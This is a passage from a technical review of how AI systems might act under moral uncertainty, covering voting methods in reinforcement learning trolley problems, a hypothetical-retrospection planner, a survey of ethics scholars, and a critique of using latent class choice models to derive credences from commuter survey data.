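Bogosian described a framework but no concrete algorithms or experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) provided early examples of both in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using agents that learn by trial and error to maximize reward. If the moral theories share a scale, such an agent can follow MEC by using the credence-weighted sum of their scores as its reward. Ecoffet and Lehman doubted that utilitarianism and deontology share a scale, so they tried two voting systems in simple grid worlds based on the trolley problem.

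Nash voting trains a separate sub-agent for each theory and gives each one an equal budget of votes. The sub-agents cast votes for or against actions, the system weights the votes by the credence in each theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. When a trolley problem is the only decision, each sub-agent spends its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with more credence wins however many people the trolley threatens. When agents faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the sub-agents learned to save votes, which made the agents somewhat sensitive to stakes.

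Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favours pushing and deontology favours doing nothing. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never chose the switch under Nash voting, but it did under variance voting when its credences in the two theories were similar. The table shows why, using Ecoffet and Lehman's scores in a simplified hand calculation with ten people on the main track and equal credences.

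| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, rescaled | Deontological, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Switch tracks | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Variance voting, like the Borda count, can be swayed by adding an irrelevant option. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories rank last, the agent became less willing to switch tracks in the ordinary trolley problem. The extra action stretches the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and ten almost disappears after rescaling. By the same kind of hand calculation, the agent switches tracks only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.50 without the doomsday action, and above 0.77 with it. Nash voting did not have this problem. Some trade-off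 is unavoidable, because Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no deterministic voting system can satisfy the Pareto principle and ignore irrelevant alternatives unless one voter dictates the outcome.

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) use no credences in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. Instead, the system's stakeholders rank the theories by priority and may leave some tied. When theories conflict, the one with higher priority prevails. For ties, the planner uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that evaluates a decision by how it would look in hindsight from each possible outcome. The team had already applied this procedure to single decisions in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), where they said it was not their place to choose one theory for machines.

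Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, critics can later fault it for passing up the chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, that criticism doesn't apply, because research had the better expected outcome at the time. The planner counts an objection to a plan's outcome when, under some moral theory, an alternative plan led to a better outcome and could have been expected to do better. For each plan, it multiplies the number of objections to each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the plan with the lowest total.

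Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute step until a delivery arrives after 200 minutes. Carla's risk without hers is 10% per step. When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner chose stealing, with an objection score of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked theory that forbids stealing raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the choice. When Carla's welfare had priority, the planner had Hal wait at home, because any risk to her outweighed everything else.

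That last result resembles fanaticism, though here the stakeholders have chosen it. The planner leaves Hal with about a one in 90 million chance of surviving all 20 steps without insulin, in order to avoid a much smaller risk to Carla. Ties raise a different problem because each theory's objections count separately, so listing two near-identical versions of utilitarianism would double its influence. Credences avoid this if the designer splits one share between the two versions. The method is also hard to scale. The test had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the team expects the computation to grow exponentially, so they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

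### Whether scholars want uncertain machines

Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, surveyed scholars who had published on AI ethics. They invited 277 between June and December 2020, and 50 took part. They used Q-methodology, which identifies groups of people who rank a set of statements similarly. Each respondent sorted 45 statements onto a grid from −5 (disagree) to +5 (agree), with a fixed number of places in each column. The analysis found five perspectives, each defined by the respondents whose sorting matched it most closely. One of the 45 statements, "Machines should be fundamentally uncertain about morality," was almost exactly Bogosian's thesis.

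| Perspective | Defining respondents | Score for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics is the way forward | 13 | −5 |
| Ethical verification is safe and sufficient | 9 | +1 |
| Machines should be morally uncertain | 8 | +4 |
| Machines cannot moralise | 9 | −2 |
| Machines as superior moral agents | 3 | −4 |

The perspective most favourable to machine ethics is also the one that most firmly rejects moral uncertainty. Q-methodology aims to discover which viewpoints exist, and Martinho and colleagues note that such studies are not meant to show how common each one is. The count of 13 opponents to 8 supporters therefore can't be generalised beyond the respondents. The team found people through their publications and through further searches based on those. Fewer than one in five of those invited finished the survey, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to finish.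 Two respondents in the largest group also left identical comments, which suggests that one person may have answered twice.

The comments, printed in the supplement to *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, also make it less clear what the scores mean. One respondent in the third group supported the statement for much the same reason as Bogosian: a machine committed to the wrong principles could behave arbitrarily badly. But several opponents seem to have understood "uncertain about morality" as lacking moral competence. One objected that autonomous machines need some form of moral capacity, and another that driverless cars can't be indifferent to morality. A third opponent cited the lack of a commonly accepted moral theory, which is Bogosian's own starting point.

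## Estimating moral uncertainty from people's choices

A machine that maximises expected choiceworthiness needs a credence for each moral theory and a score for each action under each theory. Philosophers usually stipulate both in their examples. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) proposes estimating them from people's choices in a survey. It uses discrete choice models, which estimate how much people value each feature of an option based on which options they choose.

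### From choices to weights

The data come from a 2017 experiment that Chorus, Pudane and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, had already analysed. It asked 99 people, roughly representative of regular car commuters in the Netherlands, whether they would support or oppose a series of national transport policies. Compared with the status quo, each policy raised or lowered four things:

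- vehicle tax, by €300 a year for each car owner
- travel time, by 20 minutes per working day for each commuter
- serious injuries, by 100 a year
- deaths, by 5 a year

Four features with two levels each give 16 policies. Every respondent judged all of them, which makes 1,584 choices.

The model codes an increase as 1 and a decrease as −1, multiplies each code by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the policy's utility, V. Opposing the policy has a utility of its own, V₀, which captures a general leaning for or against change. A logit model then turns the two utilities into a probability:

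P(support) = exp(V) / (exp(V) + exp(V₀))

In the model, people sometimes choose the option with the lower utility because of a random error, which covers inconsistency and whatever the researchers left out. A computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

An ordinary logit model gives everyone the same weights. A latent class choice model assumes that the population contains a few groups, or classes, each with its own weights, and estimates the weights and class sizes together. Researchers don't assign people to classes in advance. Martinho and colleagues settled on three classes and named them after what their members seemed to want.

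| | One-class model | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class share | – | 14% | 65% | 22% |
| Deaths | −0.792 | −0.561 | −1.41 | −0.36 |
| Injuries | −1.11 | −0.209 | −1.92 | −0.745 |
| Tax | −0.978 | −2.56 | −0.967 | −1.02 |
| Travel time | −0.52 | −0.119 | −0.328 | −1.72 |
| Opposing (V₀) | 0.927 | −0.519 | 1.52 | 1.24 |

The Financially-driven care mainly about tax, the only factor whose weight in their class differs significantly from zero. The Want-it-all's dislike all four drawbacks, injuries most of all, and tend to oppose policies unless the gains are large. The Efficient care most about travel time. The smallest class corresponds to about 14 people.

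The sample policy printed in the paper cuts tax and travel time but adds 100 injuries and 5 deaths a year. Its utility for the Want-it-all's is 0.967 + 0.328 − 1.92 − 1.41 = −2.035, against 1.52 for opposing it, so the model gives them about a 3% chance of supporting it. The same calculation gives 92% for the Financially-driven and 60% for the Efficient. The one-class model gives 21%, which doesn't match any of the three groups.

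### Class shares in place of credences

To connect this model with MEC, Martinho and colleagues make two substitutions. The choiceworthiness of an action under a theory becomes its estimated utility for a class, which they regard as a change of wording. The credence in a theory becomes the class share, the estimated fraction of the population that belongs to the class. The formula keeps its shape:

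V(a) = Σ P(t) × V_t(a), over all classes t.

Here P(t) is the share of class t and V_t(a) is the utility of action a for that class. Martinho and colleagues treat each class's set of weights as a "multidimensional moral theory" but decline to match the classes with utilitarianism, deontology or any other named theory.

Martinho and colleagues then imagined two AI systems that choose policies for a society: a morally certain one that uses the one-class weights, and a morally uncertain one that uses the formula above. The two systems ranked the 16 original policies identically. They then generated 5,000 random pairs of policies, letting each feature take any value between −1 and 1, and found 85 pairs (1.7%) on which the systems chose differently. In the three cases they highlighted, the uncertain system picked a safer policy that was slower, more expensive or both. In all 85, neither system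 scored its choice much more than 0.15 above the alternative, which is a small margin given that the uncertain system's scores for the original policies range from −3.1 to 5.5.

Martinho and colleagues take the 85 cases as a sign that moral uncertainty matters for AI. Whether the cases show this depends on why the two systems differ.

### One fixed set of weights

The following derivation is a hand calculation from the published estimates and does not appear in the paper. Because each class's utility is a weighted sum of the same four features, the order of the two sums can be swapped:

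Σ_t P(t) × (Σ_m β_mt × x_m) = Σ_m (Σ_t P(t) × β_mt) × x_m

Here x_m is the policy's value on feature m, and β_mt is the weight that class t gives it. The bracket on the right is the same for every policy, so the three classes collapse into one fixed weight per feature. The published utilities confirm this. Policies 1 and 2 differ only in that the first has fewer deaths and the second more, and they score 5.471 and 3.339. Half the difference, 1.066, is the averaged penalty for deaths. Similar comparisons give the other three. (The supplement to *Computer Says I Don’t Know* adds the constant for opposing to every policy's score, but this shifts all of them equally and cancels out.)

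| Penalty for | Three classes, averaged | One class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 more deaths a year | 1.066 | 0.792 |
| 100 more injuries a year | 1.430 | 1.110 |
| €300 more tax a year | 1.199 | 0.978 |
| 20 more minutes a day | 0.599 | 0.520 |

The averaged penalties are all larger, but when a system compares two policies, only their ratios matter. Suppose policy A causes 3.5 fewer deaths a year than policy B but adds 22 minutes to the daily commute. That is 0.7 units of deaths against 1.1 units of time:

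- Three classes: 0.7 × 1.066 − 1.1 × 0.599 = +0.087, so the system picks A.
- One class: 0.7 × 0.792 − 1.1 × 0.520 = −0.018, so the system picks B.

The first system accepts up to 7.1 extra minutes a day for each death avoided per year, and the second accepts up to 6.1. Policy A adds 6.3 minutes per death avoided, so the first system accepts it and the second does not. The angle between the two sets of weights also predicts how often the systems disagree. It is about 2.5 degrees in four-dimensional space, which gives roughly 70 disagreements in 5,000 random pairs, not far from the 85 observed.

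The "uncertain" system therefore makes the same choices as a certain one with slightly different weights. This is partly a feature of MEC in general, since any agent that follows it with fixed credences ends up with a single ranking of its options. Linearity makes the equivalence clearer here, because the one-class system would make identical choices if it were given the four averaged weights.

Despite the paper's title, neither system ever answers "I don't know". Respondents in the experiment could at least keep the status quo, but the systems had to pick one of two policies. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studies how people and AI models allocate kidneys, and includes the option of flipping a coin. It argues that indecision can reflect an unresolved moral conflict rather than noise. People often decline to make a definite choice when the considerations are closely balanced.

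A system could do something similar using the information in the latent class model. The 16 policies form 120 pairs. In 65 of them, one policy is at least as good on every feature, and all three classes prefer it. The other 55 pairs involve a trade-off, and the classes disagree on 46 of them, according to a count from the published utilities. The one-class and three-class systems agree on all 55. The 1.7% figure measures the distance between two averages, and averaging has already removed the conflict between the classes, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the policies are morally contested. A system that kept the classes separate could report the split or hand the case to a person, though it would do so for most trade-offs if any disagreement between classes were enough to trigger it.

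### Popularity as evidence

Martinho and colleagues defend using shares of support in place of credences by noting that both lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The formula therefore works with shares, but a share of support is not a degree of belief.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two ways of using people's disagreement. A compromise solution uses it to find a fair or acceptable outcome, while an epistemic solution treats it as evidence about what is right. Robinson classes the model by Martinho and colleagues as epistemic because it belongs to the literature on moral uncertainty. But finding the correct moral theory may be more like finding the correct theory of physics, and Robinson warns that votes would then yield a "folk morality" as unreliable as folk physics. An epistemic method would also have to account for how reliable each respondent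 is, which the latent class model does not do.

The model is easier to defend as a compromise in which larger groups get more influence. It may then be fair even if the majority is mistaken, but it no longer represents a machine's doubt about morality. Robinson doesn't think either kind of solution is safer in general. The choice should depend on moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and how much is at stake. This risk depends heavily on the quality of the information.

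The survey choices alone can't separate moral views from personal preferences. Robinson distinguishes moral disagreement from a clash of preferences, as when one friend wants to ski on holiday and the other wants to snorkel. The survey described the tax cut as applying to each car owner "including yourself", so a vote for lower tax could express a view about fair taxation or simply a wish to pay less. Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff (2021) acknowledge in *Models of moral decision making* that their field built its models for consumer preferences rather than for morally right choices, though they also call moral choice models "an obvious candidate" for giving artificial agents a moral compass. Martinho also knew the general objection, since the survey of AI ethics scholars reprinted in her doctoral thesis, *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2022), includes the statement that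 implementing societal preferences in machines is wrong because it derives "an ought from an is".

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue more generally that combining people's judgments only moves moral reasoning somewhere else, often out of sight, and can't replace it. They distinguish social aggregation, which combines the views of different people, from uncertainty aggregation, which weights moral perspectives by their probability. Martinho and colleagues put the results of social aggregation into the formula for uncertainty aggregation.

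Baum and Slavkovik list design choices that need a moral justification: who counts, how to represent their views, and which procedure combines them. In the transport example, only car commuters count, although cyclists and pedestrians also die on the roads. The survey represents the commuters' views through four features that the researchers chose. The procedure is a weighted average. Baum and Slavkovik separate evaluating the options from deciding which of them are permissible, but the transport model only evaluates them, so it rules nothing out. Under the averaged weights, a tax cut of about €53 a year for each car owner makes up for one extra death a year.

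### Votes, averages and the size of the weights

Martinho and colleagues' formula averages utilities rather than counting votes, so it needs a common scale across the classes, just as MEC does across theories. Yet they say that the framework "overcomes common objections of incomparability" because it treats moral uncertainty as a vote among theories.

Averaging the classes' preferences can lead to a different choice than a vote, even if both methods weight each class by its share of the population. Suppose one policy makes the commute 30 minutes shorter than another but causes 3.5 more deaths a year. The Financially-driven and the Want-it-all's, who together make up 78% of the population, prefer the safer policy by 0.21 and 0.50. The Efficient prefer the faster one by 2.33. Their preference is strong enough that the weighted average favours the faster policy by 0.15, so the system chooses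 it against the majority's preference. A weighted vote would choose the safer policy, but it would also let the Want-it-all's decide every choice between two policies, since they hold 65% of the votes.

Giving weight to strong preferences is reasonable if the model measures their strength, but logit weights also reflect how consistently people answer. Researchers can't observe how large people's random errors are, so the model fixes the variance of the errors at π²/6 in every class. A class that answers consistently therefore gets larger weights than one that answers erratically, even if both make the same trade-offs. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt show that researchers can misinterpret their results when they overlook this, and that the reported weights vary with arbitrary decisions about normalisation.

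How consistently people answer affects the system's choice only when it averages across classes. Within one class, consistency multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. If the Efficient had made the same trade-offs but answered more erratically, so that all their weights were half as large, the result in the last example would change from +0.15 to −0.10 and the system would choose the safer policy. A class would lose influence because its members answered the questionnaire carelessly, or perhaps because they found the questions hard.

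It is unclear how much this matters in the Dutch data. The three classes' weights are similar in overall size, and rescaling each class's utilities to the same variance, as variance voting does, would raise the influence of the Efficient by only about a fifth relative to the others. Rescaling would remove differences in consistency, but also any real differences in how much the classes care.

### The case for a few classes

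Martinho and colleagues say there is no clear-cut answer to which of their two systems should prevail when the outputs differ, but they generally favour the morally uncertain one. They see its small number of classes as a compromise between ignoring moral differences and modelling every individual. This approach connects to the theory of moral uncertainty, explains people's choices better than a single set of weights, and avoids the long computing times of individual-level models.

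The better fit means that the model predicts people's choices more accurately, but it doesn't show that acting on the average is morally better. The argument about computing time doesn't support stopping at three classes either. With linear utilities, a designer could also average the weights of 99 individuals into four numbers once and store them, although estimating each person's weights reliably from 16 answers would still be difficult. Martinho and colleagues also criticise earlier work for averaging people's preferences into one profile, because this can neglect marginal views, but their own formula produces such a profile too.

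To choose the number of classes, they recommend statistical measures that reward fit and penalise complexity. One is the Bayesian Information Criterion:

BIC = k × ln N − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of estimated parameters, N the number of choices and L the likelihood of the observed choices under the model. A lower BIC is better. Martinho and colleagues tried one to four classes, and the BIC fell each time, from 1,479.3 to 1,400.3, 1,369.5 and 1,361.0, so the best model by this criterion would have at least four classes. They judged that too many to interpret meaningfully and looked instead at how much each extra class improved the log-likelihood, relative to the one-class model. The third class improved it by 5.2% and the fourth by 3.7%. Their threshold was 4%, so they chose three classes.

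Three classes are easier to describe than four, which is a fair reason to choose three when the aim is to explain a population to readers. It is a weaker reason when the classes determine what a machine does, because the machine uses only the averaged weights, and a fourth class could shift them. The system also treats the class shares as exact, although the data can't establish that the Efficient outnumber the Financially-driven.

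Martinho and colleagues call their formula a restricted version of MacAskill's framework because it leaves out his methods for theories that only rank actions. They also suggest replacing the linear utility function, and related work has focused on alternatives to it. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus and colleagues), the earlier study of the commuter data, had already added penalties to the logit model for trade-offs that people may find morally objectionable, such as those between goods from different spheres of life. *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (Smeele, Chorus and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 277 studies and concluded that conventional linear models are risky for moral decisions, because people also rely on emotions, rules of thumb and convictions about rights. It proposes combining choice models with machine learning, which can find more complicated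 patterns. *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with taboo trade-offs on health decisions, where lives may compete with money.

With such penalties, four fixed weights would no longer fully describe the averaged system. It could, for example, rule out accepting more deaths for small tax cuts while still trading tax against travel time. But as long as it averages the classes and picks the option with the highest score, it will give a definite answer to every question on which the classes disagree.
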